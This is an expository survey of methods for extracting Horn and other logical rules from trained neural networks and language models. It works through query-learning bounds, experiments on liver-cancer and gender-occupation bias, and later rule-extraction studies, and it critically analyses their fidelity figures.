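The network has only 67,108,864 possible inputs, so the last bound is about 40 times the number of queries needed to try them all. The membership bound exceeds that number once k passes about 1,560, which is one input in 43,000. These are worst-case figures, and a real run may need far fewer queries. But for this many variables, the guarantee is useful only if the network is very nearly Horn.

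Blum and colleagues say that the algorithm runs in polynomial time if k is polynomial in |V| and |env|. They expect real-world data to have short formulas, but a short formula can still produce a large k. The single rule ⊤ → (a ∨ b) rejects every input in which a and b are both false, which is a quarter of all inputs. Each rejected input is the intersection of two accepted inputs, one with a added and one with b added, so all the rejected inputs are non-Horn negative examples. With 26 variables, this rule gives k = 16,777,216.

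### As hard as learning any formula

Blum and colleagues also argue that a better method is unlikely to solve the problem in general, because any method that learned envelopes quickly could also be used to learn arbitrary formulas in conjunctive normal form quickly. They give each variable v a twin v̂, which lets them turn each rule of the original formula into a Horn rule, and add (v ∧ v̂) → ⊥ and v ∨ v̂ so that exactly one of the two is true.

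The envelope of this new formula leaves out v ∨ v̂, which isn't Horn, but includes all the translated rules, so replacing the twins with negations in those rules gives back the original formula. A learner for envelopes can work on the new formula even if we can only ask questions about the original one. If the learner asks about an input in which some pair doesn't have opposite values, we answer "no". We translate any other input back and ask about the original. We can translate the learner's equivalence queries in the same way.

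The proof has a gap, however. Blum and colleagues give a short list of rules as the whole envelope of the new formula, but the list can be incomplete. Suppose the original rules are a → (b ∨ c), b → d and c → d. They imply a → d, which is Horn and so must be in the envelope. But none of the listed rules applies if a is the only variable known to be true, so a → d doesn't follow from the list.

This matters because they allow the learner time polynomial in the length of the envelope, and the real envelope may be much longer than their list. The envelope probably can't always be short, because forward chaining on it determines whether a partial assignment can be completed to a model of the original formula, and that problem is NP-complete in general. The hardness result does hold if the learner's time must be polynomial in the length of the formula it is approximating. That is a demanding limit,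 though, since just writing out a long envelope could exceed it.

Angluin and colleagues report a related result for an easier goal than exact learning, in which the learner can make membership queries and only has to predict the target's answers on new inputs. Allowing even two variables in the "then" part of a rule makes this as hard as it is for arbitrary formulas in conjunctive normal form. When they wrote, no one knew whether those formulas could be learned in polynomial time, even approximately, and they cite cryptographic evidence that membership queries don't help. If this is impossible, Horn formulas are at the limit of what one can learn efficiently in this way.

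### Random samples in place of equivalence queries

A network can answer membership queries but not equivalence queries. To approximate an equivalence query, we usually draw random inputs, run the network on each, and compare its outputs with those of the current rules. Any input on which they disagree serves as a counterexample. If there is none, we treat the answer as "yes".

For the size of the batch, Persia and Ozaki cite the formula

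(1/ε) · log₂(|H| / δ)

Here ε is the share of inputs on which we allow the rules to be wrong, δ is the probability we accept of exceeding that share, and |H| is the number of possible Horn functions. For 26 variables, |H| is roughly 2^10,400,600. With ε at 1%, the formula requires over a billion examples, about 15 times the number of possible inputs.

This formula is stricter than necessary. It ensures that a single sample will expose every bad Horn formula at once, which matters if the learner chooses its formula after seeing the sample. In an equivalence query, the formula is already fixed when we draw a new batch, so the batch only has to expose that one. If the formula is wrong on at least a share ε of inputs, the probability that a batch of size s misses every error is at most (1 − ε)ˢ. Kautz and colleagues use this reasoning in their own version of the algorithm and divide the permitted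 failure probability among all Q equivalence queries. A batch size of

(1/ε) · ln(Q / δ)

is then enough. For 26 variables, a Horn target with 20 rules, ε of 1% and δ of 5%, this comes to about 1,000 examples per query. All 1,061 equivalence queries together need around a million runs of the network, so sampling costs far more than the 10,800 membership queries.

The final rules are therefore probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, they disagree with the network on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn in the same way. This guarantee is weaker than an exact match. Angluin points out that one can turn a fast algorithm that learns from equivalence queries alone into a PAC learner, but the reverse isn't always possible.

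The guarantee doesn't mean that any individual rule is sound. If a network rejects every male nurse except one born in Europe before 1875, a batch may easily miss the exception, and the rule (nurse ∧ male) → ⊥ will stay in the formula. The guarantee also doesn't mean that the rules are informative. If the network rejects fewer than 1% of random inputs, a formula with no rules is within the 1% limit. Persia and Ozaki had this problem with their medical network. Batches that were too small often contained no counterexample, so the algorithm stopped with few or no rules.

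Blum and colleagues drew their samples only from the 1,980 inputs with at most one value per attribute, so the guarantee covers only those inputs. Running a language model on all 1,980 instead of sampling would answer the equivalence query exactly on that set.

Sampling causes a further problem for functions that aren't Horn. If the network rejects an input that the rules accept, either a Horn rule is missing or the input is a non-Horn negative example. The algorithm can't distinguish these cases until it has received accepted inputs whose intersection is that input. Sampling therefore keeps finding non-Horn negative examples until the algorithm has excluded nearly all of them, one at a time, whereas the modified equivalence query can answer "yes" as soon as the envelopes match.

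For the majority function on 21 variables, the envelope has no rules, so the algorithm starts with the correct answer. But the network rejects about 500 of the first 1,000 random inputs, and each rejection counts as a disagreement. To bring the error below 1%, the algorithm would have to exclude over a million inputs individually. In practice, one has to stop the algorithm after a fixed number of equivalence queries, and the rules it has by then may not be sound. In the run on {a → ⊥, b ∨ c}, stopping after two counterexamples would have returned d → b, a rule that the accepted input {c, d} breaks.

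## Horn rules extracted from trained networks

Persia and Ozaki extracted Horn rules from a network trained on liver-cancer data, and Blum and colleagues extracted them from four language models. Both teams limited the number of equivalence queries, so the algorithm could stop before its rules matched the network. The liver-cancer rules agreed with their network on 94.2% of test inputs, but a formula with no rules might have done nearly as well. Blum and colleagues reported no such figure. If their rules are right, none of the four language models is exactly Horn under the encoding they used.

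### A network trained on liver-cancer records

The data describe 165 patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, a form of liver cancer. A year after diagnosis, 102 were alive and 63 had died. Each record has 49 features, but about 10% of the values are missing and only eight patients have complete records. Dividing the numerical features into ranges and adding a variable for the negation of each variable gives 204 variables in total.

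Persia and Ozaki turned the patient records into Horn rules instead of training the network on them directly. Each rule had one known feature as the "then" part and the others as the "if" part. The target consisted of these rules and those that stop a variable and its twin from both being true. They generated random incomplete inputs and labelled each one by whether it broke a rule of the target. Few did, so they added inputs built to break the rules from the patient records, which gave them 200 accepted and 200 rejected examples. They tried 4,080 combinations of layer sizes and learning rates and kept the most accurate network, which had five hidden layers and was 96.1% accurate.

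Incomplete inputs let the algorithm test a whole rule with one query. Persia and Ozaki count an incomplete input as satisfying a formula if some way of filling in its unknown values satisfies it. To test (a ∧ b) → c, the algorithm can make a and b true, make c false and leave everything else unknown. If the target rejects this input, it rejects every completion, so the rule holds. But a network has learned this convention only from examples, so it might reject the incomplete input and still accept one of its completions. The algorithm would then add a rule that the network breaks.

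The algorithm could make up to 100 equivalence queries and ran for about 60 hours. Extracting a decision tree from the same network took Persia and Ozaki about 120 hours. They then compared the answers on a new sample of inputs.

| Compared | Share of inputs with different answers |
|---|---|
| Extracted rules and network | 5.8% |
| Network and target | 6.0% |
| Extracted rules and target | 9.2% |
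| Decision tree and target | 8.4% |

Since there are only two possible answers, the first three figures determine how the rules' errors overlap with the network's. The rules repeated the network's mistake on 4.7% of inputs and made a new mistake on 4.5%. On another 1.3%, the network was wrong and the rules were right. As a description of the network, the rules succeed on the 4.7% and fail on the 1.3%, even though the 1.3% are an improvement for predicting survival.

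The decision tree was slightly closer to the target than the Horn rules were, but Persia and Ozaki don't report how often the tree agreed with the network. The other figures imply only that the tree and the network differed on between 2.4% and 14.4% of inputs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the tree or the rules describe the network better.

The sampling guarantee doesn't cover these rules either. Persia and Ozaki's formula for the batch size gives at least 70,000 inputs per equivalence query, whatever error they allowed. If the batches resembled the test sample, a batch that large would almost certainly have contained a counterexample to a formula that is wrong on 5.8% of inputs. So the algorithm must have stopped because it had used up its 100 queries.

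### What a disagreement of 5.8% means

A formula with no rules accepts everything, so it disagrees with a network on exactly the inputs that the network rejects. A disagreement of 5.8% is therefore very good if the network rejects half of the test inputs, but hardly better than having no rules if it rejects 6%. Persia and Ozaki write that their network rejects relatively few inputs, but they don't give the percentage.

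The extracted rules have about 40 conditions each. If each condition is true in at most half of random inputs, all 40 are true in fewer than one input in a trillion. The target's rules, which come from whole patient records, are also long, so the target accepts almost every random input in which no variable is true together with its twin.

If the test inputs were random in this sense, the network wrongly rejected nearly all of the 6.0% of inputs on which it differed from the target. A formula with no rules would then also disagree with the network on about 6.0% of inputs, so 60 hours of extraction would have improved the match by 0.2 percentage points.

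But the test sample, like the training data, may have contained many inputs built to break the patients' rules. A formula with no rules would then do badly, and 5.8% would be a good result.

Twenty of the extracted rules, each with about 40 conditions, are also in the target, which suggests that at least the batches contained inputs with many true variables. The algorithm shortens counterexamples by intersecting them, which never makes more variables true, so it can find a rule with 40 conditions only if it gets a counterexample in which all 40 are true. Purely random sampling would almost never produce one.

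Those 20 rules are better evidence than the 5.8% that the method can recover something the network learned, because it would not find a rule with 40 conditions by chance. But they are a small part of the target, which has at least one rule for nearly every patient. The algorithm also found other rules that follow from the target. The network was trained to reject inputs that broke the patients' rules, so some of the 20 may reflect training examples it memorized.

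Persia and Ozaki noticed that their networks became more accurate, and the extracted rules better, when the training examples had more missing values. An input that breaks a rule with most of its values missing narrows down which variables matter, whereas a complete input leaves all 204 as candidates.

The experiment did not test whether trained networks tend to be Horn. The target was Horn and the labels contained no errors, so the training data were about as favourable as they could be. Persia and Ozaki also did not check whether the network's accepted inputs were closed under intersection.

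### Gender and occupation in four language models

Blum and colleagues used the base and large versions of BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), language models that other people had trained on ordinary text. In each query, the model filled in "He" or "She" before "was born [period] in [continent] and is a [occupation]", and the input counted as accepted if the pronoun matched the person's gender.

They began with the 60 occupations that earlier researchers had found most gender-biased in BERT-base. For each one, they took real people from the database Wikidata, put their details into the sentence and averaged the difference between the probabilities of "He" and "She". They picked ten occupations that showed a clear bias and had enough people in the database. They then ran the algorithm on each language model ten times with each limit on equivalence queries (50, 100 and 200).

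With 50 queries, a run took a little over an hour for the base versions and about two hours for the large ones. With 200 queries, it took 12 to 13 hours for the base versions and 15 to 16 hours for the large ones. All 120 runs together took about 33 days of computing.

With 200 queries, five rules turned up in all ten runs for all four language models:

- (nurse ∧ male) → ⊥
- (priest ∧ female) → ⊥
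- (mathematician ∧ female) → ⊥
- (footballer ∧ female) → ⊥
- (banker ∧ female) → ⊥

These rules have no conditions on period or continent, so they cover everyone in the five occupations.

The language models differed on the other five occupations. The table gives the "then" parts of rules that appeared in at least seven of the ten runs with 200 queries, along with any extra conditions those rules had.

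| "If" part | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lawyer ∧ female | ⊥ | Australia | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| diplomat ∧ female | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | Oceania |
| dancer ∧ male | ⊥ if born in Europe, North America or South America | ⊥ | ⊥ if born in Africa or Oceania | ⊥ |
| singer ∧ male | none | ⊥ | none | ⊥ if born 1951–1970 |
| fashion designer ∧ male | none | Americas; before 1875 | ⊥ if born in Australia | ⊥ |

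The rule (diplomat ∧ female) → Oceania describes an exception in RoBERTa-large's choice of pronouns, though it looks absurd as a claim about diplomats. The model writes "He" for diplomats from everywhere else, but apparently writes "She" for at least some from Oceania. The rule appeared in all ten runs with 200 queries, so it is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. With 100 queries, no rule about diplomats appeared in seven or more runs for this model.

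The exception doesn't extend to Australia, which Blum and colleagues listed as a separate place of birth. They also listed "Americas" alongside North and South America. The language model's output therefore seems to depend more on the word in the sentence than on the region it names.

Blum and colleagues treat rules found in at least seven of ten runs as the most relevant and reliable, but a rule can recur that often and still be unsound. With 100 queries, seven runs on RoBERTa-large produced (singer ∧ male) → before 1875. With 200 queries, fewer than seven runs produced this rule, and eight produced the weaker rule (singer ∧ male ∧ born 1951–1970) → ⊥. The longer runs probably found a singer born after 1875 for whom the language model writes "He".

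The rules could have been checked with much less computation. Gender doesn't appear in the sentence, so there are only 660 different sentences, counting those with unknown values, and 60 of them are about nurses. Running a language model once on each of the 60 would show whether (nurse ∧ male) → ⊥ is sound for these descriptions. After deciding how to treat a missing gender, one could run the model on all 660 to find every sound rule, the fidelity of the extracted formula, and the number k of non-Horn negative examples. The 2023 preprint gives neither fidelity nor k.

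### Blank occupations and the closure test

Even without the full list of answers, the extracted rules show that the language models are very unlikely to be Horn. If two people have different occupations, their intersection has no occupation, so its sentence contains the phrase "not known occupation". For a given period and continent, the language model has to choose one pronoun for that sentence.

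Suppose the model writes "She" for nurses and dancers and "He" for bankers and priests. If it writes "He" when the occupation is unknown, it accepts a female nurse and a female dancer but rejects their intersection, a woman with no known occupation. If it writes "She", it accepts a male banker and a male priest but rejects their intersection, a man with no known occupation. In either case, the accepted inputs are not closed under intersection.

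A language model therefore can't be Horn under this encoding if it writes "She" for two of the occupations and "He" for two others in even one combination of period and continent. The rules for BERT-large and RoBERTa-large imply that this happens in every combination. The rules about dancers imply that it also happens in the base versions for some continents, such as Europe for BERT-base and Africa for RoBERTa-base. So if these rules are sound, all four functions are non-Horn, as Blum and colleagues expected.

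The rules also imply that k is at least 60 for each of the two large language models, because each of the 60 combinations of period and continent, counting unknown values, produces at least one non-Horn negative example. Each language model accepts 660 descriptions that include a gender, one for each sentence.

However, this failure is weak evidence of how the language models treat nurses or bankers. A complete description has exactly four true variables, one each for period, continent, occupation and gender. Two different complete descriptions share at most three, so their intersection always has a blank. If the function rejects impossible combinations, such as two continents of birth, every non-Horn negative example is an incomplete description. Every blank except a missing gender produces an awkward phrase such as "not known occupation", which is probably rare in the language model's training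 text.

Horn rules can match any language model exactly if only complete descriptions are considered. For each description the model rejects, a rule with that description's four variables in the "if" part and ⊥ in the "then" part excludes it and no other complete description. The model rejects half of the 900 complete descriptions, so 450 such rules are always enough. A short rule such as (nurse ∧ male) → ⊥ replaces 45 of them.

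### One sentence and ten biased occupations

Blum and colleagues chose occupations that already showed a clear bias, so they were almost certain to find rules about gender. They present the experiment mainly as a demonstration of the method, and the rules agree with their simpler measurements. The rules also include exceptions for particular places and periods, which averages over whole occupations could not have revealed. A University of Bergen master's thesis, *Investigating Biases in Rules Extracted from Language Models*, took the same approach with BERT and RoBERTa and also reports biases similar to those from earlier methods, along with more complex relationships between attributes.

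Blum and colleagues also conclude that bias towards women is more common than bias towards men. The rules extracted from the base versions exclude women from all six occupations that people associate with men, while nursing is the only occupation from which men are excluded in every version. But a language model that writes "He" unless the context strongly favours "She" would produce the same pattern. It would yield (banker ∧ female) → ⊥ even if it didn't associate banking with men any more than other jobs. Occupations without a known bias would have helped separate the two explanations, but the experiment included none.

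The results may also depend on the wording of the test sentence. Blum and colleagues cite a finding that changing the tense of such a sentence changes the links between gender and occupation. They tested only one sentence, which gives the occupation in the present tense even for people born before 1875, so the rules describe how these language models complete that sentence.

### Decision trees and other later extractions

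Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues extracted decision trees from BERT-based language models (*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, 2024). They were concerned with how accurately a tree represents the original network, so they adapted a tree-learning algorithm to produce trees that are probably approximately correct under certain conditions. In the Horn experiment, a run that used up its equivalence queries had no such guarantee.

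The trees again indicated occupational gender bias, and Ozaki and colleagues say the tree format makes it easier to see which occupations are most affected. Decision trees can express any Boolean function, so even a tree that fits a language model perfectly would not show that a Horn formula can describe the model.

Automata, like Horn formulas, may not fit a network exactly. An automaton reads a sequence one item at a time, moving between a fixed, finite number of states. *Actively Learning from Machine Learning Models with Queries and Counterexamples* (Ozaki, 2024) discusses attempts to extract automata from recurrent networks, which also read sequences one item at a time. The standard algorithm for learning automata from queries assumes that some automaton matches all the answers. In experiments by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, the networks' answers did not always meet this assumption, much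 as a language model's answers may not fit any Horn formula.

Ozaki also describes early work on extracting ontologies, which are sets of general statements about categories, such as "every nurse is a person", from language models. Researchers found a statistical correlation between language models' answers and ontologies written by experts. This comparison measures accuracy, since it takes the experts' ontology as correct. To measure fidelity, one would have to extract an ontology from a language model's answers and test it on further answers from the same model. Language models that write free text may answer a yes-or-no question with neither yes nor no, and the researcher then has to decide how to count the reply.

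## How many rules it takes to match a network

A network that no Horn formula fits may still have a short description in rules of another kind. Every network with true/false inputs has some complete list of rules, so what matters is how long that list has to be, and how often a list short enough to read gives the same answer as the network. Researchers have found short rules that match small networks, and the last layers of larger ones, on roughly 90% to 99% of test inputs. They have had much less success with the middle layers of larger networks.

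### Fidelity, accuracy and size

Extracting rules from a network involves a tradeoff between fidelity, which is how often the rules agree with the network, and the number of rules. The shortest description is a constant answer such as "always no". The longest has one rule for every input the network accepts, which just reproduces the network's truth table. A network has a useful short description if the first few rules remove nearly all of the disagreements that a constant answer leaves.

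Many papers report only the accuracy of the extracted rules, which is how often they agree with the correct labels. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time may make the same mistakes, or may share none and disagree on 20% of cases. If the network's accuracy is a, the rules' accuracy is r, and a + r is at least 1, then fidelity, which is how often the rules agree with the network, lies between a + r − 1 and 1 − |a − r|. Rules that correct the network's mistakes, as the liver-cancer rules sometimes did, gain accuracy but lose fidelity.

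Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Explained Networks*, list accuracy and fidelity as separate measures of an extracted formula. They design their networks so that training keeps the structure simple and the extracted formulas short. We can therefore infer little from these formulas about networks trained without this aim.

### Rules that count their conditions

An M-of-N rule applies if at least M of its N conditions hold, whereas an ordinary rule applies only if all of its conditions hold. For example, the rule 2-of-{X₁, X₂, ¬X₃} is equivalent to three ordinary rules, one for each pair of conditions. In 1993, Towell and Shavlik used M-of-N rules to describe a network's hidden units, deriving the rules from the units' weights.

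Of the common forms of rule, the M-of-N rule is the closest to a threshold unit. It is a threshold unit that gives each plain condition a weight of 1 and each negated condition a weight of −1. The example above is the unit X₁ + X₂ − X₃ ≥ 1. A single M-of-N rule, 11-of-21, expresses the majority function that otherwise takes 352,716 rules.

Most threshold units have unequal weights, though, and an M-of-N rule may only approximate them. The unit 2a + b + c ≥ 2, for example, accepts an input if a is true or if b and c are both true. No M-of-N rule matches it on all eight inputs. The rule "a" is wrong only when b and c are true and a is false, and the rule 2-of-{a, b, c} is wrong only when a is true and b and c are false.

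### Layer by layer through a deep network

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, measured how well M-of-N rules describe the individual neurons of deep networks. Neurons in these networks output numbers, so the method first has to turn them into true/false variables:

1. For the neuron to be explained, choose the cut-off that gives the most information about the network's final answers. The neuron counts as true above it.
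2. For each neuron that feeds into it, choose the cut-off that gives the most information about the neuron to be explained. Negate the inputs with negative weights.
3. Rank the inputs by the size of their weights.
4. For every N, take the N highest-ranked inputs and try every M. Keep the rule with the lowest value of E + β·C.

E is the share of test examples on which the rule and the neuron disagree. C measures the rule's complexity. It is the logarithm of the number of conditions in the rule when written out with "and" and "or", divided by the highest value possible for that number of inputs, so it runs from 0 to 1. A larger β favours simpler rules. For a neuron with 128 inputs, the ranking leaves only 8,258 rules to try.

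Odense (2019), in *Layerwise Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Deep Neural Networks*, the doctoral thesis behind this work, goes through one neuron in the first layer of a network that classifies pictures of clothing. The neuron sees a patch of 25 pixels. Raising β gave four rules in turn:

| Rule | Agreement with the neuron | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 pixels | 93.9% | 0.227 |
| 2 of 4 pixels | 92.3% | 0.138 |
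| 2 of 3 pixels | 90.0% | 0.099 |
| 1 pixel | 67.0% | 0 |

Four pixels do almost as well as six, but even the most complex of these rules disagrees with the neuron on 6.1% of examples.

The main experiment used three networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Each had two layers of small image filters, a layer of 128 units and a final layer with one output per digit. Two differed only in the function that the filter neurons apply to their weighted sums. The third was first trained to compress and reconstruct the images, and then only its final layer was trained to classify the digits.

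In the two networks trained directly on the digits, only the final layer had rules that were both short and faithful. The 128-unit layer was the hardest to describe. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect that each of its units depends on many inputs that are individually too weak to be included in a rule but have a large effect together. In the second layer of the compressing network, rules with a complexity of 0.144 still had an error of 6.1%.

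Odense also extracted rules from the final layers of networks for other tasks. Each agreement figure is an average over the rules for the network's outputs.

| Task | Agreement, no penalty (complexity) | Agreement, β = 0.1 (complexity) |
|---|---|---|
| Faces of 40 people | 100% (0.03) | 99.9% (0.024) |
| Handwritten digits | 99.6% (0.7) | 98.7% (0.06) |
| Clothing | 99.3% (0.28) | 98.8% (0.06) |
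| Quality of used cars | 99.9% (0.18) | 99.7% (0.0) |
| DNA promoters | 99.1% (0.9) | 96.4% (0.06) |
| Protein location in *E. coli* | 96.8% (0.145) | 96.5% (0.06) |

The logarithm makes the reduction in complexity look smaller than it is. With 128 inputs, a complexity of 0.7 corresponds to a rule such as 44-of-89, and a complexity of 0.06 to a rule such as 4-of-8. For the digits, cutting the rules from around 90 hidden units to around eight therefore lowered fidelity by less than one percentage point.

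These percentages should be compared with a baseline. If each output counts as true mainly for its own digit, a rule that always answers "no" agrees with it about 90% of the time. With 40 faces, such a rule agrees about 97.5% of the time. The short rules remove most of the remaining disagreement, so the result for final layers still holds.

The paper's abstract lists the compressing network among the successes, but according to the results section, no rule of any complexity accurately described that network's final layer. The text gives the average error for the digit networks' final layer as 0.013%. This is probably meant to be the fraction 0.013, or 1.3%, since the table shows 98.7% agreement.

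Rules that match each layer well do not necessarily match the whole network well. Odense and d'Avila Garcez gave each rule the true values from the layer below. If each rule instead used the outputs of the rules for that layer, mistakes would build up. If 128 rules each matched their neuron 95% of the time and erred independently, all 128 would be right on only about one input in 700, although many of the mistakes might not affect the final answer.

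Some of the failure in the hidden layers may come from the method. A cut-off treats a value just above it the same as one ten times as large, and M-of-N rules ignore differences in weight. To see how much the restriction to M-of-N rules worsens the results, Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared their method on small networks with CORELS, a slower program that finds the best possible list of rules for a given penalty on length. At similar complexity, CORELS was between about half a point and three points better, but it ran out of memory on the DNA network. They tentatively conclude that short rules for hidden layers may not exist.

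In a side experiment, researchers altered 1,000 digit images so that the network misclassified all of them, then replaced its final layer with the most complex M-of-N rules. The rules classified 376 of the images correctly. They were therefore more accurate than the network on these images, but their fidelity to it was at most 62.4%, because they disagreed with the network on every image they got right.

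### Exact translation into decision diagrams

Some small networks can be described exactly. Shi and colleagues translated whole networks of threshold units into decision diagrams. A decision diagram tests one variable at a time, like a decision tree, but paths merge when the remaining decision is the same. If the question is whether at least 11 of 21 variables are true, the remaining decision depends only on how many have been true and false so far, so the diagram contains just 121 tests. A diagram for the parity of 21 variables contains 41 tests, while describing the same function with rules takes over a million rules.

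The same method works for any threshold unit with whole-number weights, because only the running total matters. The diagram's size grows at most in proportion to the number of inputs times the combined size of the weights and threshold. Shi and colleagues translated each neuron, then joined the results along the network's connections, using a more general kind of diagram that is easier to combine.

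Their networks distinguished two handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels, so each network had 256 true/false inputs, and there were about 10⁷⁷ possible images. They trained the networks with smooth neurons and then replaced these with threshold units. The diagrams match the resulting networks on every image.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Nodes in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
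| 0 or 1 | 98.74% | 5,900 |
| 1 or 2, first random start | 98.18% | 1,298 |
| 1 or 2, second random start | 96.93% | 203 |

Networks with the same task and design can need descriptions of very different lengths. The two networks for 1 and 2 had the same design and training data, yet one diagram is over six times as large as the other. The network with the smaller diagram was also easier to fool. On average over all possible images, flipping 3.62 pixels was enough to change its answer, compared with 11.77 for the other network.

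A diagram with 5,900 nodes is too large for a person to read, but a computer can use it to find short sound rules. For one image of a 0, the shortest sound rule has only three conditions. If three particular pixels are white, the network classifies the image as a 0, whatever the other 253 pixels are. Shi and colleagues set those other pixels to make the image look like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0, so the rule is always true of the network but unreliable for recognizing digits.

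They also found that most pixels can push the network's answer in only one direction. If this were true of every pixel, flipping some of the inputs would turn the network into a decreasing function, which is always Horn. But a few pixels can push the answer either way, so this argument doesn't show that flipping inputs can make the network Horn.

The method won't scale to networks of ordinary size. Translating even one neuron is NP-hard, and although rounding the weights helps, each extra digit kept makes the diagram much larger. In tests on single neurons with 256 inputs that tell 0 from 1, neurons with weights rounded to two digits were 98.6% accurate, but all ten attempts with five digits ran out of memory. Shi and colleagues do not report how often the rounded neurons agreed with the originals.

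### NeuroLogic and rules for a language model

*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from one chosen layer rather than working layer by layer. For each class, it looks for neurons that are usually above some cut-off for members of the class and below it for everything else. It keeps the best few and records which of them are on for each training example of the class. Each on-off pattern becomes the "if" part of a rule, and a decision tree then condenses the list. Finally, it describes each neuron in terms of the network's inputs.

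The table compares NeuroLogic with two earlier extraction methods, ECLAIRE and CGXplain, and with C5.0, a standard decision-tree program, on four small benchmarks. It gives each method's fidelity, with the average number of rules in brackets.

| Data | C5.0 | ECLAIRE | CGXplain | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (artificial) | 53.0% (1) | 91.4% (87) | 92.4% (4) | 90.3% (11) |
| Breast cancer, receptor status | 89.3% (22) | 94.7% (48) | 94.7% (6) | 92.7% (6) |
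| Breast cancer, tumour type | 89.3% (13) | 89.4% (30) | 89.1% (5) | 92.0% (4) |
| Telescope signals | 85.4% (58) | 87.4% (392) | 91.5% (7) | 90.8% (6) |

More rules did not mean higher fidelity. On the telescope data, six or seven well-chosen rules matched the network better than 392 did. No method got above 95% fidelity on any of the four datasets, so every rule list disagreed with its network on at least one input in 20.

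In the tumour data, only 8.7% of patients have the rarer type, so always predicting the more common type would be right 91.3% of the time. None of the four methods reached that accuracy. How good a fidelity of 92.0% is depends on how often the network itself predicts the rarer type.

Geng and colleagues also claim that their rules are far shorter, with an average of 2.7 conditions on the tumour data compared with 27.8 for CGXplain. The larger number is probably a total for the whole list. If such figures were averages, ECLAIRE's rules for the telescope data would have 1,513 conditions each, although the data have only ten features. NeuroLogic's own figures must be averages, because its length on XOR, 6.8, is less than its number of rules, 10.8. Multiplying the number of rules by their average length gives NeuroLogic a total of about ten conditions on the tumour data, which is still fewer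 than 27.8. On the telescope data, its total is about 22, compared with 11.6 for CGXplain.

They then applied NeuroLogic to DistilBERT, a language model with six layers and 66 million weights, which a developer had trained further to label tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. They call their method the first that can extract general rules from such a model, though Blum and colleagues had already extracted Horn rules from BERT. Rules taken from the first layer were 38.92% accurate. Accuracy rose with every layer, reaching 80.58% at the sixth, compared with 80.59% for the language model itself. The sixth layer produced 114 rules with about five conditions each.

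Those last two figures imply only that the rules and the language model agree on at least 61.2% of tweets, so the match between the figures doesn't establish near-perfect fidelity. The rules are also about neurons in the last layer, after most of the language model's processing, so their success fits what Odense and d'Avila Garcez found for final layers.

Translating the rules about neurons into rules about words made them readable but lost much of their accuracy. Geng and colleagues hid individual words to see which ones, when hidden, switched off the main rule for sadness. In the sixth layer these were mostly words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression", whereas in the first two layers they were mostly words such as "the", "of" and "at". The word list detected sad tweets with an F1 score of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for a standard dictionary of emotional words. F1 penalises both misses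 and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Four rules for breast cancer, eight for diabetes

In *From MLPs to Logic*, a paper for the LogicNN workshop in July 2026, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie extracted rules from two networks trained on tables of medical data. They trained a decision tree to imitate each network and turned every path through the tree into a rule. Then they removed rules, one at a time and in groups, and estimated how much each remaining rule contributed to the predictions.

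| | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Original network's accuracy | 94% | 77% |
| All extracted rules | 89% (14 rules) | 72% (31 rules) |
| Selected rules | 92% (4 rules) | 73% (8 rules) |

All of these figures measure accuracy. Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity and list it among their measures but give no value for it. The accuracies imply that the four rules agree with the breast-cancer network on between 86% and 98% of cases, and the eight rules with the diabetes network on between 50% and 96%.

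Removing rules made the lists more accurate, so the discarded rules had been making the predictions worse. They may still have correctly described the network's mistakes. Alsowail and colleagues sometimes call the translation exact, but they explain that only the step from the tree to the rules is exact, because the tree approximates the network. They don't compare their rules with a tree trained directly on the patients' diagnoses, so it is unclear whether the network was needed to find them. The study is good evidence that a few rules can diagnose these patients nearly as well as a network, but it does little to show that a few rules describe the network.

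### A few interactions for each input

Quanshi Zhang's research group makes a stronger claim, that a small number of AND and OR "interactions" account for a trained network's output on any given input. Their method divides one input, such as a picture, into n parts and masks parts by replacing them with a neutral value. It records the network's numerical score for every possible choice of masked parts.

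An AND interaction is an effect that appears only when all the parts in some set are visible. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) has the example of a dog's nose, tongue and cheek, which together form a snout and raise the score for "dog". If v(L) is the score when only the parts in L are visible, the AND interaction of a set T is

I(T) = the sum, over all subsets L of T, of (−1)^(|T| − |L|) · v(L)

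For two parts, the interaction is the score with both visible, minus the scores with each one alone, plus the score with neither. If the scores are 5, 1, 1 and 0, the interaction is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3, so the two parts together add 3 to what they contribute separately.

An OR interaction is an effect that appears when at least one part in the set is visible, such as when either of two patches of spotted fur is visible. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* proves that this is an AND interaction with "masked" and "visible" swapped, much as flipping variables can turn a rule with "or" into a Horn rule. Allowing both kinds can greatly reduce the number of interactions needed. For example, the function "at least one of ten parts is visible" takes one OR interaction or 1,023 AND interactions.

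The AND interactions among the visible parts always add up to exactly the network's score. This holds for any function, so a perfect match is not evidence of simplicity. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) acknowledges that n parts can have up to 2ⁿ AND interactions and 2ⁿ OR interactions, or 2,048 in total for ten parts. The group's main claim is that nearly all of them are close to zero.

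Their proof of this for AND interactions assumes three conditions, which *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) sets out:

- The network has no interactions among more than some fixed number of parts.
- The network's average score rises as more parts become visible.
- Masking parts does not lower the average score too steeply. With k′ parts visible, it is at least (k′/k)ᵖ times the average with k parts visible, for some constant p.

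The number of interactions that matter then grows no faster than n^ξ/τ, where ξ depends on how smoothly the network responds to masking and τ is the size below which an interaction is negligible. If ξ is small, this is far below 2ⁿ for large n. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) concludes from the swap of "masked" and "visible" that OR interactions are also few.

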